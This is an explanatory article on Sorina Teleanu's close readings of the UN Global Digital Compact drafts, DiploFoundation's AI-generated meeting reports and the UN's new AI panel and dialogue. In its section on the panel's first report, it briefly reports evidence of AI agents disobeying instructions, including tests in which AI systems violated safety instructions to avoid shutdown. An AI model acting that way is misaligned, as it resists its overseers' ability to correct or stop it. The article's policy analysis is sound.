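# Sorina Teleanu on UN AI governance and the Global Digital Compact

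## Sorina Teleanu, DiploFoundation and the UN processes they follow

Sorina Teleanu is a Romanian researcher on digital policy and the Director of Knowledge at DiploFoundation, a Geneva non-profit that trains diplomats. Her best-known work is a set of close readings of the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence (AI) that UN member states adopted in September 2024. She compared its drafts during the negotiations and later wrote a book about the compact.

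Diplomats use such readings because many delegations have nobody free to do their own. Teleanu also has a reputation in Geneva for knowing the older agreements the compact builds on. At a session there on 30 May 2024, a week before negotiators were due to start on the text article by article, an audience member called her the person in the city who best knew the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN's long-running process on digital development. The record of that session, Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024), consists of a machine-generated transcript and summaries, and its flaws matter to anyone quoting her.

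### Career

Teleanu studied international relations and European studies at the Lucian Blaga University in Sibiu, then became an adviser to the Romanian parliament's committee on information and communications technology. She had no technical background, and in the Internet Society's *Profile on Sorina Teleanu* (2017) she recalled that for the first year she "read and read", until she heard of DiploFoundation and took its online course on internet governance. Her work in parliament covered privacy, data protection and writing EU internet rules into Romanian law. The Internet Society, which supports the development of the internet, then sent her as one of its ambassadors to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual open discussion forum on internet policy.

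From 2011 to 2016 she also served on the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The College of Europe lists her as "a representative" of the Romanian government there. Most other biographies, including one from the IGF (2025), give her title as "alternate representative", meaning a deputy.

In 2015 she helped found the South Eastern European Dialogue on Internet Governance (SEEDIG), a regional offshoot of the IGF. The Internet Society credited the first meeting largely to her efforts and counted 150 participants from 19 countries in the region and from elsewhere. She later chaired SEEDIG's executive committee, and was still chair in 2020, when SEEDIG's *Sorina Teleanu* listed her as an independent consultant. By then she had already worked at DiploFoundation as a senior researcher. She had also been a member of the group that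 advises the UN Secretary-General on the IGF's programme, and had worked for the forum's secretariat as a fellow and consultant. By the 2023 IGF she was back at DiploFoundation in her present post. She also teaches digital diplomacy as a visiting professor at the College of Europe.

She has therefore worked inside some of the institutions she now assesses. One dispute around the compact is whether new UN bodies on AI duplicate the older internet bodies, one of which she helped to run.

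Her report on China and digital standards, written before the compact, shows how she handles a contested subject. Standards are the technical rules that let devices and networks from different makers work together. They drew diplomats' attention in 2020, when China proposed that the UN's telecommunication agency design a new internet protocol. For *The geopolitics of digital standards*, Teleanu (2021) used the standards bodies' rules, membership data and documents, Chinese policy papers, and anonymous interviews with 27 experts. She tried but failed to interview Chinese participants in standard-setting, so her account of China's aims relies on published policy and what outsiders told her. She mainly found that China's growing presence in these bodies is planned, and that the country wants to produce and export international standards instead of consuming them. She called the fear of a more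 state-driven system legitimate, but reasoned that China could bring one about only if others opposed it too weakly. She left open whether Chinese actors already dominate the bodies. Her recommendations address diversity and due process in the whole system, and she advised against measures that merely react to one country.

### DiploFoundation and Digital Watch

Malta and Switzerland founded DiploFoundation in 2002. According to Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation*, its mission is to increase the power of small and developing states to influence their own futures. Its main work is teaching. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) states that it offered 30 certificate courses that year and that its alumni network had more than 7,850 members.

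It also runs the Geneva Internet Platform, a meeting place for digital policy supported by the Swiss authorities, and through it the Digital Watch website. In 2024 Digital Watch published more than 3,000 short updates, along with newsletters and standing pages on negotiations such as the compact. Many of its pages are unsigned, and their views are the organisation's rather than Teleanu's. The platform also holds informal briefings for Geneva's technology attachés, particularly those from small and developing states. In 2024 these covered the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI in February, the first draft of the compact in April and the final text in October.

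DiploFoundation's income was €3.15 million in 2024, up from €2.86 million in 2023. Its named supporters include the Swiss authorities, the government of Malta, the European Union, the Ford Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and, until June 2024, the US mission to the UN in Geneva. The accounts report income as a single figure, so Switzerland's share is unknown, but the tie is close. *Digital Diplomacy*, a Swiss government speech given in Malta about twenty years after DiploFoundation was founded, called the organization an important support for Switzerland's strategy on digital foreign policy. Switzerland hosts the UN's Geneva offices, which is relevant when DiploFoundation takes a position on whether digital questions belong in Geneva or New York.

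### AI-assisted meeting reports

For years DiploFoundation's staff reported on UN meetings by hand. Andrijana Gavrilović, who edits Digital Watch, described the routine in a session at the IGF in Riyadh in December 2024 (IGF 2024, session captions). A reporter would sit through ninety minutes of discussion and then write for two hours, up to three times a day. By the third report, she said, the sentences no longer made much sense.

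Software now does most of the writing. Staff record the session, and a speech recognition system produces a transcript within about half an hour. A staff member marks where each speaker starts and stops so the system can match words to speakers' names. A large language model then condenses the transcript, often 17 pages or more, into a report of roughly 1,000 words. It also analyses each speaker's arguments, lists agreements and disagreements, and makes a diagram linking speakers to topics. Gavrilović said the capacity was 50 reports a day.

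Language models sometimes invent facts, and a participant in Riyadh asked how DiploFoundation deals with this. Jovan Kurbalija, its executive director, replied that the tendency is built into the models but that his team had reduced it to a minimum. Their system first looks up relevant paragraphs in documents that staff have annotated, and the model composes its answer from those paragraphs. He had not noticed any inventions, and asked the audience to report any they found. The technique does little, however, to correct words that the speech recognition system got wrong.

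DiploFoundation took more care over a pilot project on ten meetings of the UN Security Council. The Swiss government, its partner in the project, said that the two had trained the system on official transcripts of about twenty Council meetings. According to Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council*, specialists helped identify over 400 topics and corrected the question-and-answer tool in about ten rounds. The same article gives the total speaking time as 201,221 minutes, but that number is in seconds, so the correct total is just under 56 hours.

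Teleanu's part in the reporting is only partly clear. In Riyadh she introduced the system and operated the screen during the demonstration. Kurbalija said that he, Teleanu and Gavrilović are among the people who choose each day's highlights. He also cited her annotated copy of the compact as an example of the expert notes that feed the system. Nobody at the session said she checked individual transcripts or summaries.

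Digital Watch warns in a disclaimer on the May 2024 report that the page is not an official record, that the DiploAI system generated it automatically from the recording, that the system's spelling mistakes remain uncorrected, and that nobody can guarantee its accuracy. In *IGF 2025 Highlights by DiploAI and experts* (2025), Digital Watch described its newer personalised updates as "expert-verified", which suggests more human checking of those updates.

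In the May 2024 report, one UN process became two events, probably because of a transcription error. The session mixed French and English. A speaker from the floor asked whether 2030 would be a better time than 2025 for a major review, and mentioned that the following year would bring what the transcript has as "OSS plus 20". The speaker probably said "SMSI plus 20". SMSI is the French abbreviation for WSIS, whose twenty-year review was due in 2025, and it seems to appear elsewhere in the transcript as "Smith", "SMIS plus 20" and "SMS 6 plus 20". The analysis of the audience's arguments then listed "OSS + 20" as an event near 2030, separate from WSIS. The prose summary, which ends with a note that its spelling and grammar need no correction, called it the twentieth anniversary of the "Open Source Summit" and left out the speaker's question about timing.

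Unfamiliar abbreviations had caused the same trouble a year earlier. In *A Global Compact for Digital Justice*, Digital Watch's 2023 report on an IGF session, the IGF appears as "Inter-institutional facilitation" and the Global Digital Compact (GDC) as the "Global Development Community".

The transcript of Teleanu's own remarks in May 2024 is also faulty. She mentioned a UN body that already works on data governance, probably the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD). The transcript has "CSCD", and the analysis of her arguments repeats the error. One of her answers begins mid-sentence. A suggestion about merging several UN documents appears first under the moderator's name and then, partly repeated, under hers.

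The analysis also has a fault of substance. Teleanu began to list the compact's new AI bodies, and named a scientific panel on risks and a "contact group". Renata Dwan, an adviser to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, then described them differently, as a panel meant more to share knowledge of trends than to look at risk, a yearly global dialogue, and a fund. Teleanu thanked her and went on. The analysis attributes the risk panel and the contact group to Teleanu as her arguments and omits Dwan's reply.

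Anyone who quotes Teleanu from these pages should therefore check the recording where one exists. The summaries help readers find where in a meeting a subject came up, but they are much weaker evidence of what a person thinks. The IGF's captions, which a human types, need similar caution, and the IGF warns that they are not an authoritative record. Texts that Teleanu signed are more reliable sources for Teleanu's views.

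DiploFoundation has also tried using AI to draft agreements. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) presents three experimental versions of the compact. DiploAI generated two of them, 1,043 and 2,706 words long, around a diplomatic meeting in Geneva on 19 and 20 March 2024. It used the rapporteurs' notes, the participants' exchanges with a chatbot and background documents. Students wrote the third at a summer school in the Netherlands in August 2023, with AI assistants helping them develop their negotiating positions. Teleanu's name does not appear in the introduction to the drafts.

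The two generated texts prove only that AI can write prose much like the UN's. The longer one has two separate principles on respect for cultural context, in nearly the same words. It supports both keeping data centres under national jurisdiction and moving data across borders, and addresses the conflict by stating that the rules on location will not "unduly restrict" that movement. The shorter one contains no new body for AI, although creating such bodies was among the main proposals in the real negotiations two months later. At the May session, Teleanu joked that since everyone was talking about AI, they could put all the UN's digital documents through an AI system and get a single one out. She called it "a stupid suggestion", and added that the point was to do concrete things with the result.

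### The UN processes in order of date

- 2003 and 2005: Governments held WSIS in two parts, in Geneva and Tunis, and agreed on goals for spreading information technology that the UN still follows up.
- 2006: The IGF, which WSIS had called for, met for the first time as an open forum where governments, companies, civil society and engineers discuss internet policy without negotiating binding decisions.
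- December 2023 and September 2024: The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), 39 experts whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed, published an interim and then a final report on how the world might govern AI.
- 22 September 2024: Member states adopted the compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on reforming international cooperation.
- August 2025: The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts assess evidence about AI for member states.
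- July 2026: The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) met for the first time, in Geneva, with the aim, in the words of the United Nations' *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, that "every country, large and small, has a voice" in shaping the technology.

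## What her reading of the compact's drafts shows

The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the negotiations on the compact and wrote its drafts. They released the zero draft, the first negotiating text, on 1 April 2024. Rev.1 followed on 15 May, Rev.2 on 26 June, Rev.3 on 11 July and Rev.4 in August, and member states adopted the compact on 22 September.

Teleanu followed the process for 18 months, according to *WEBCAST 8 NOV* (2024), the Internet Society's notice for the launch of her book. Digital Watch published her annotated copies of the zero draft and Rev.1 during the talks. The book, *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, came out on 8 November 2024, 47 days after the compact was adopted.

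Someone other than Teleanu, probably Kurbalija, wrote the preface to her book. DiploFoundation's *Just-in-time publication* (2024) reprints the preface without a name. The writer highlights two findings. The number of concrete targets fell as the drafts advanced, and negotiators often fell back on agreed language, or wording from earlier UN documents, during controversies. The writer adds that the book uses colours to separate facts from interpretation and relies on the publicly available drafts and papers. Teleanu invited the writer to contribute the preface, so the writer is hardly a neutral judge, but anyone can check both findings against the drafts.

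### How she compares drafts

Teleanu's *WSIS Backgrounder* (2024) is the fullest signed example of her method. The slides, which the Caribbean Telecommunications Union put online, are dated 28 May 2024, 13 days after Rev.1. For each part of the compact, she summarised the commitments, listed the main changes since the zero draft with their paragraph numbers, and posed questions. She set these beside the needs that internet forums for the Caribbean and for small island states had identified in April 2023. On connectivity, the forums had asked for infrastructure that can withstand natural hazards. Teleanu noted that the draft left out submarine cables and asked whether this was a "missed opportunity".

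On another slide, she traces each topic through seven documents, starting with the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. Her entry for AI in that report is "Promote regulation of AI". By Rev.1, this had become an objective to strengthen the international governance of emerging technologies.

Many of her questions are about whether a sentence obliges anyone to do anything. She asked what was "truly actionable" in the chapter on the digital economy, citing verbs such as "promote", "encourage" and "foster". Rev.1 called on technology companies and social media platforms to be accountable for abuses, and she asked whose abuses these were.

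Changes in the verbs weakened the compact's commitment to a proposed UN advisory service on human rights and technology. In the zero draft, states requested a proposal for the service from the Secretary-General. In Rev.1, they only supported his call for it, with voluntary funding, and Teleanu asked whether anyone had shown willingness to pay. Digital Watch's unsigned article *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) reports that in Rev.2, states merely took note of what the UN's human rights office was already doing, within its existing resources.

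One entry in Teleanu's short slides is slightly misleading. She described a change in the data chapter as a move from committing to develop international frameworks to recognising an urgent need for stronger international data governance. The zero draft already recognised that need, one paragraph before the commitment. Rev.1 kept the recognition and deleted the commitment. It also added a new negotiation on data governance, with the aim of consensus by 2030, which she listed separately.

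### The numerical targets

In May 2024 Teleanu gave universal access at 10 megabits per second by 2030 as an example of a very specific goal, but observed that other commitments were broad, with little or no detail on how to carry them out. The next draft no longer specified a speed. The table below extends the comparison to the adopted text and comes directly from the drafts, not from Teleanu's analysis.

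| Goal for 2030 | Zero draft and Rev.1 | Rev.2 | Rev.3 and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of basic broadband | Under 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% | Unchanged | "accessible to the widest section of the population" |
| Internet speed for everyone | At least 10 megabits per second | "sufficient speeds and reliability" | Same as Rev.2 |
| People with basic digital skills | 80% | Unchanged | "as many as possible" |
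| People with intermediate or advanced skills | At least 60% | Unchanged | No number |

The adopted compact contains none of these four numbers. The speed was removed between 15 May and 26 June, and the other three were removed in the two weeks before 11 July, when the co-facilitators circulated the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). Progress under the replacement wording is hard to measure. If the poorest 40% of a country earn an average of $100 a month, the original price target requires a basic subscription to cost less than $2, which anyone can check with price lists and income data. The adopted wording sets no threshold.

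The commitment to set connectivity targets also became weaker. In the zero draft, states would "agree common targets". In Rev.2 they would only develop targets, and in Rev.3 the wording is "develop and strengthen". Numerical targets could still appear in other documents, but states no longer promise to agree on them together.

An environmental goal changed in a similar way. In the zero draft, the goal was carbon-neutral equipment and mobile devices. Rev.2 changed this to designs able to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and Rev.3 kept only a general aim of sustainable design with climate change in mind.

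The preface's finding therefore holds for the best-known targets, but some other commitments stayed in the compact or grew stronger. The United Nations' *Annex I*, the adopted text, keeps the aim of a 50% increase in the data available to monitor the UN's development goals. Rev.2 added hospitals to the commitment to connect every school, and it added a promise not to restrict the free flow of information in ways that break international law. Digital Watch's article on that draft found lighter language in some places and stronger in others.

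### The AI paragraphs

The zero draft contained three new proposals on AI: a scientific panel, an annual dialogue and a fund. The panel would assess risks and opportunities, report every six months and give early warnings. The dialogue would bring together experts from civil society, universities, the technical community, companies and government AI safety institutes. The Secretary-General would launch the fund in 2025, with an initial target of $100 million, to pay for data, computing power and training.

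Teleanu's slides show how Rev.1 changed these plans. It widened the panel's subject to include other emerging technologies and dropped the six-month interval and the early warnings. It turned the dialogue into an "International Contact Group" of government experts, with the other groups only supporting its work. The fund kept its $100 million. Teleanu asked what exactly the panel was expected to do, what would happen to its outputs, and "What really changed?"

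She did not say why these changes happened, and the slides stop at Rev.1. DiploFoundation's analysis of Rev.2 is unsigned. Digital Watch reported that the panel would again deal only with AI and would no longer help develop common definitions and methods of assessment. Under the same objective, the aim had changed from promoting "scientific consensus" to promoting "scientific understanding". The contact group was a dialogue again, and the draft no longer specified a sum for the fund.

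The adopted text keeps the panel and the dialogue but describes them in less detail. The panel is to be independent and geographically balanced, but the compact sets no timetable for its reports. The dialogue is open to governments and other stakeholders and takes place alongside existing UN meetings. States left the terms of both bodies to a later negotiation, and both now exist. On the fund, the compact only asks the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for AI training and capacity, taking into account the Advisory Body's recommendation of a global fund.

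Teleanu's question about the panel's purpose thus became harder to answer from the text as the talks went on. In Rev.1, governments appeared to have excluded everyone else from the dialogue, the main AI meeting, but six weeks later that was no longer the case.

### Agreed language on the internet

The preface's other finding was that negotiators often reused agreed language, and the slides contain an example. The zero draft credited the IGF with a role in maintaining a free and secure internet at the "governance, content and technical layers". Rev.1 called the IGF the central forum for discussion of public policy issues related to the internet. Teleanu identified this as "Tunis language". The Tunis Agenda, a document from the second WSIS meeting in 2005, created the IGF and lists discussing such issues among its tasks.

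She also quoted the co-facilitators' explanation of their changes: "We do not seek to prejudice the forthcoming WSIS+20 review". They had kept the passage short because that review was due to decide on the IGF's mandate in 2025. By their own account, they were avoiding a decision that belonged to another negotiation, a somewhat different motive from the one in the preface, which was to settle a dispute by using old wording.

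The wording changed again in later drafts. Rev.2 cited the Tunis Agenda by name in the same paragraph and added a reference to the NETmundial principles, which came out of a 2014 meeting on internet governance in Brazil. Rev.3 removed both references from that paragraph and called the IGF the "primary multistakeholder platform" for internet governance issues. It also added a phrase about each group's "respective roles and responsibilities", which echoes the Tunis text.

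ICANN also compared the versions. Its staff had been talking to diplomats in New York about the negotiations, and it concluded in *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) that negotiators had listened to the technical community. ICANN has an interest in saying so, but its account identifies one group that was pressing for particular wording, which a comparison of drafts could not have done.

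### Who asked for the changes

Teleanu's slides don't attribute any change to a particular delegation, which is reasonable because it is easy to guess wrongly. The zero draft mentioned the EU's data protection regulation and an African Union convention as frameworks to draw on, and Rev.1 deleted both references. A year earlier, the Caribbean and small-island forums had asked for rules "not modelled solely on the existing European models". Teleanu covered the deletion and the request in different chapters of the same presentation and did not connect them. Small islands may have won the change, but they had no obvious reason to remove an African convention. States that dislike binding privacy rules would have wanted both references gone.

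Other sources explain a little of what happened from July onwards. The co-facilitators put Rev.3 under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed if no state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation. International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reported that the objections affected 35 paragraphs, including principles and objectives, and that the co-facilitators planned to settle them in separate talks with ambassadors. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, named the EU and the G77, the main group of developing countries, among the objectors. These objections came after Rev.3, so they cannot explain why it had dropped the price and skills targets.

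In *A New Era In Digital Governance*, Wainaina and Marani identified the subjects on which delegations clashed, including data flows, human rights, military uses and the role of groups other than governments. The drafts support their finding on military uses. Rev.2 added international humanitarian law, the law that applies in armed conflict, to the foundations of digital cooperation. Rev.3 removed it and limited the whole compact to "the non-military domain". The drafts don't show which delegations wanted this.

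The public record was also thinnest when most of the numbers disappeared from the drafts. On 19 July, ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) complained that Rev.3, unlike all earlier revisions, was not publicly available. The UN later posted it, but its page of revisions ends with that draft. The DNS Research Federation's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* described bargaining "behind closed doors" over Rev.4. The UN technology envoy's office held an open consultation on Rev.4 on 22 August, and an unofficial copy became public on 28 August. Teleanu's method depends on published texts, so it works better for the spring of 2024 than for the summer.

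### Critics of the process and its politics

Several critics objected to how governments had negotiated the compact. In *a brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact*, Komaitis (2024), a fellow at the digital policy and disinformation research group DFRLab, called such negotiations "convoluted" and "out of reach". The Internet Society's Gaballa (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, wrote that governments had settled the text "with limited input from other stakeholders". Teleanu's slides give these critics some support, because they show a draft in which civil society, academics and companies lost their direct seats in the AI dialogue. But comparing drafts cannot establish who took part in the negotiations or whether anyone there listened. The dialogue could have returned in Rev.2 because of outside lobbying, pressure from some governments or both.

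During the talks on Rev.4, Bot Populi, a website that covers digital policy from a social justice perspective, published an essay calling the compact a return to "a failed free market playbook". The essay objected to the compact's reliance on markets for connectivity and AI infrastructure. The wording on connectivity supports this objection, since the text from the zero draft to Rev.3 seeks investment from governments and others, "in particular the private sector".

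That phrase also shows a weakness in reading drafts for changes, because an assumption that stays the same in every version never appears in a list of changes. Teleanu's slides cover the new funding promises in detail but do not discuss whether private investors should have the leading role. They do contain evidence against the idea that the drafts moved steadily towards the market. She marked "equitable" as a new principle in Rev.1, where it calls for tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power. That wording was still in Rev.3.

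The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was more favourable. In its 2025 policy brief on the compact, it called the agreement a remarkable step forward for representation and coordination, but said that consensus had been hard to reach and that there was considerable confusion about how the compact fits with existing UN mechanisms. In Geneva in May 2024, Teleanu had warned of duplication, and her slides show which UN bodies were to carry out or review each objective under Rev.1.

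Money is a particular concern for developing countries, and the later drafts add language on it that her May slides could not cover. Rev.2 stated near the beginning that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". In UN usage, "means of implementation" refers to money, technology and training. Neither earlier draft had this sentence. Rev.3 removed it and added a principle on strengthening partnerships to provide developing countries with those means. The principle still lists financial resources but omits "predictable", which was probably the most useful word in Rev.2's sentence for a government planning a network over ten years.

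## What the UN's AI panel and dialogue can and cannot deliver

The Advisory Body, which the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023, recommended both a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI. Its members came from 33 countries, and the UN chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They finished an interim report in under two months. In it they set out five principles for new AI institutions, for example that governance should include everyone and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. Their final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed on 19 September 2024 with seven recommendations:

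- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue, twice a year
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for developing skills and capacity
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The members' main argument for acting through the UN was that most countries had no part in existing efforts. They examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the G20's principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group.

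Member states adopted the compact three days later. In it, they decided to create the panel and the dialogue, but for the fund they only requested financing options. They did not create a new AI body from any of the other four recommendations. The final report probably had little influence on these choices, since the panel, the dialogue and the fund had all been in the zero draft since April.

Teleanu appears to have published no signed analysis of either report, and there are no known comments by her from 2025 or 2026 on the panel, its findings or the Geneva meeting. Her known views on the panel date from May 2024 and come from her slides on the compact and her exchange with the UN adviser Renata Dwan in Geneva.

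### Consensus on risks or knowledge of trends

In Digital Watch's transcript of that exchange, Teleanu says the panel is "supposed to come up with this consensus around risks", while Dwan puts sharing knowledge of trends with all countries first. The draft at the time partly supported Teleanu's description because it still aimed at "scientific consensus". That phrase later became "scientific understanding", which is closer to Dwan's description and is also in the panel's final mandate.

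Reaching a scientific consensus on AI risks and sharing knowledge of trends call for different panels. A consensus panel has to settle contested questions, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and publish a common answer. A government that rejects the answer then has to explain why. A panel that only shares knowledge can publish sooner and present rival findings side by side, but each government can then pick the finding that suits it.

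Tony Oweke, who had earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compared the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. An assessment takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised. However, a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it. No government approves the AI panel's reports, so the panel can work faster but lacks this advantage.

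In practice, the panel has combined the two descriptions. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The members said they broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. Risks take up a large part of the summary, so Teleanu's description was closer to the report's content than Dwan's reply suggested.

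### The mandates

The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts for the panel, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. Each year they write one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They may also write shorter briefs on specific themes.

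Governments and other stakeholders meet for the dialogue once a year for up to two days. Topics include safety, human rights, open-source models, gaps in capacity, and how to make different countries' rules compatible. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, points out that this summary carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it.

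The General Assembly created less than the Advisory Body had recommended:

| Subject | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | Annual report, quarterly digests, special reports on new risks | Annual report, with thematic briefs if the panel wants them |
| Scientific consensus | Panel identifies areas of consensus each year | No mention |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year |
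| Serious AI incidents | States share them voluntarily at the dialogue | No mention |
| Staff and money | New AI office in the Secretariat | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules, inspect a company or compel anyone to act. The panel's mandate is to analyse "existing research", so it has no right to see what AI companies keep to themselves. Military AI is outside both mandates. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the problem of technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the resolution does not address.

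The resolution also leaves out how the panel should work. A plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, whereas the AI panel's chairs have to write the panel's. Oweke attributed this to governments' failure to agree on more detailed principles. Developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any route for government influence. Drafts of the resolution lost detail as the talks went on, much as the compact's AI paragraphs had. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported that the 4 June version had less on the panel and the dialogue than earlier ones.

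Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. But by Oweke's count, four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Funding may be another difficulty, because Chatham House reported that the UN office supporting the panel and the dialogue would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, some of them from technology firms. The resolution requires donors to make their contributions public, which lets outsiders see a conflict of interest but does not remove it.

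### Results since February 2026

The General Assembly did not repeat its consensus of August 2025 when it appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. It approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The panel nevertheless has two American members, the maximum for any country. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

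The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) announced that a comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but use is far lower in poorer countries.

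The panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) will follow instructions. It cited growing evidence of agents disobeying instructions, including laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time that evidence exists.

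The panel has the same problem with its own timetable. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. The thematic briefs could help, but Oweke noted that they get less scientific scrutiny.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an event page by a German political foundation, reports around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries.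 By either count, far more countries took part than in any of the initiatives the Advisory Body had examined.

The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use it well as well as access to it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
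- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to these statements, and none includes a deadline, a sum of money or a named party who must act. They are also the co-chairs' observations, which no state has formally accepted.

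The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have a harder task than the first. The resolution requires its co-chairs to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the General Assembly's review of the compact in the session that begins in September 2027. At that review, states may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

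### Setting agendas

Chatham House, a London policy institute, called the new bodies "mostly powerless" in 2025 but thought they could still set agendas and create norms. It argued that all states could accept the bodies because their modest design threatened nobody, and that a norm most of the world has discussed can influence behaviour without being binding.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) described a proposal from the Geneva meeting for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives instead of adding a regulator above them. Smaller groups of countries would pool computing power or write common standards, such as for detecting deepfakes, and others could adopt the results. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027, with countries starting from shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common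 way to report incidents.

A company in a small country could then test its product once and use the results in several markets. This is the most achievable of the proposals because it needs no agreement between the United States and China, but it would do little about the companies that build the most powerful systems. Chatham House conceded that the approach could not bind either country and could fragment the rules further if handled poorly.

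### Negotiating a roadmap

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation in January 2026, proposed that the dialogue produce a roadmap setting priorities and the order in which to address them. The case for negotiating such a text, instead of issuing a co-chairs' summary that commits nobody, is that governments have to take positions on it. Anyone can later compare the priorities they agreed on with what they did.

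The second Dialogue offers an opening for this, because its consultations are the only part of either mandate that requires governments to agree on something substantive. Joris de Mooij argued in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the months before May 2027 will determine whether broad participation can become common political understanding. He identified the main obstacle as universal participation itself, which gives the process its legitimacy but also pulls any agreement towards the lowest common denominator.

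The compact lost its numerical targets for internet access and skills during the talks, which is a discouraging precedent for a roadmap on AI. The roadmap would have to go through the same kind of negotiation, and the largest powers disagree more sharply about AI. It could still be useful if it covered only a few subjects and made clear who would do what.

### Keeping AI governance out of the UN

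The US government rejects the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration believes that international bodies tend to favour burdensome regulation and are open to growing Chinese influence. It also regards talk of existential risk from AI as ideological.

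The administration's alternative is to export American technology and standards. Partner countries would build their own AI systems on secure US infrastructure. This is a serious offer for a government that needs working technology soon, and the UN has nothing comparable. Its AI fund is still only a proposal, and Chatham House listed American cuts to UN funding among the obstacles to launching it. The worry about Chinese influence also has some basis, since China strongly supports UN governance of AI and has aligned itself with developing countries at the UN.

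The argument is a weak objection to these two bodies, though, because neither can exercise central control and the panel cannot even recommend a policy. It would be stronger against a later body with power to regulate. American exports would also leave many countries relying on systems they cannot inspect, a dependence the panel identified as a problem.

### Whether evidence and discussion change anything

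All three positions depend on whether shared evidence and regular discussion change what states and companies do. If so, the panel and dialogue may be worth having even without power. Otherwise, a better roadmap will not help much, and the US government has little reason to fear either body.

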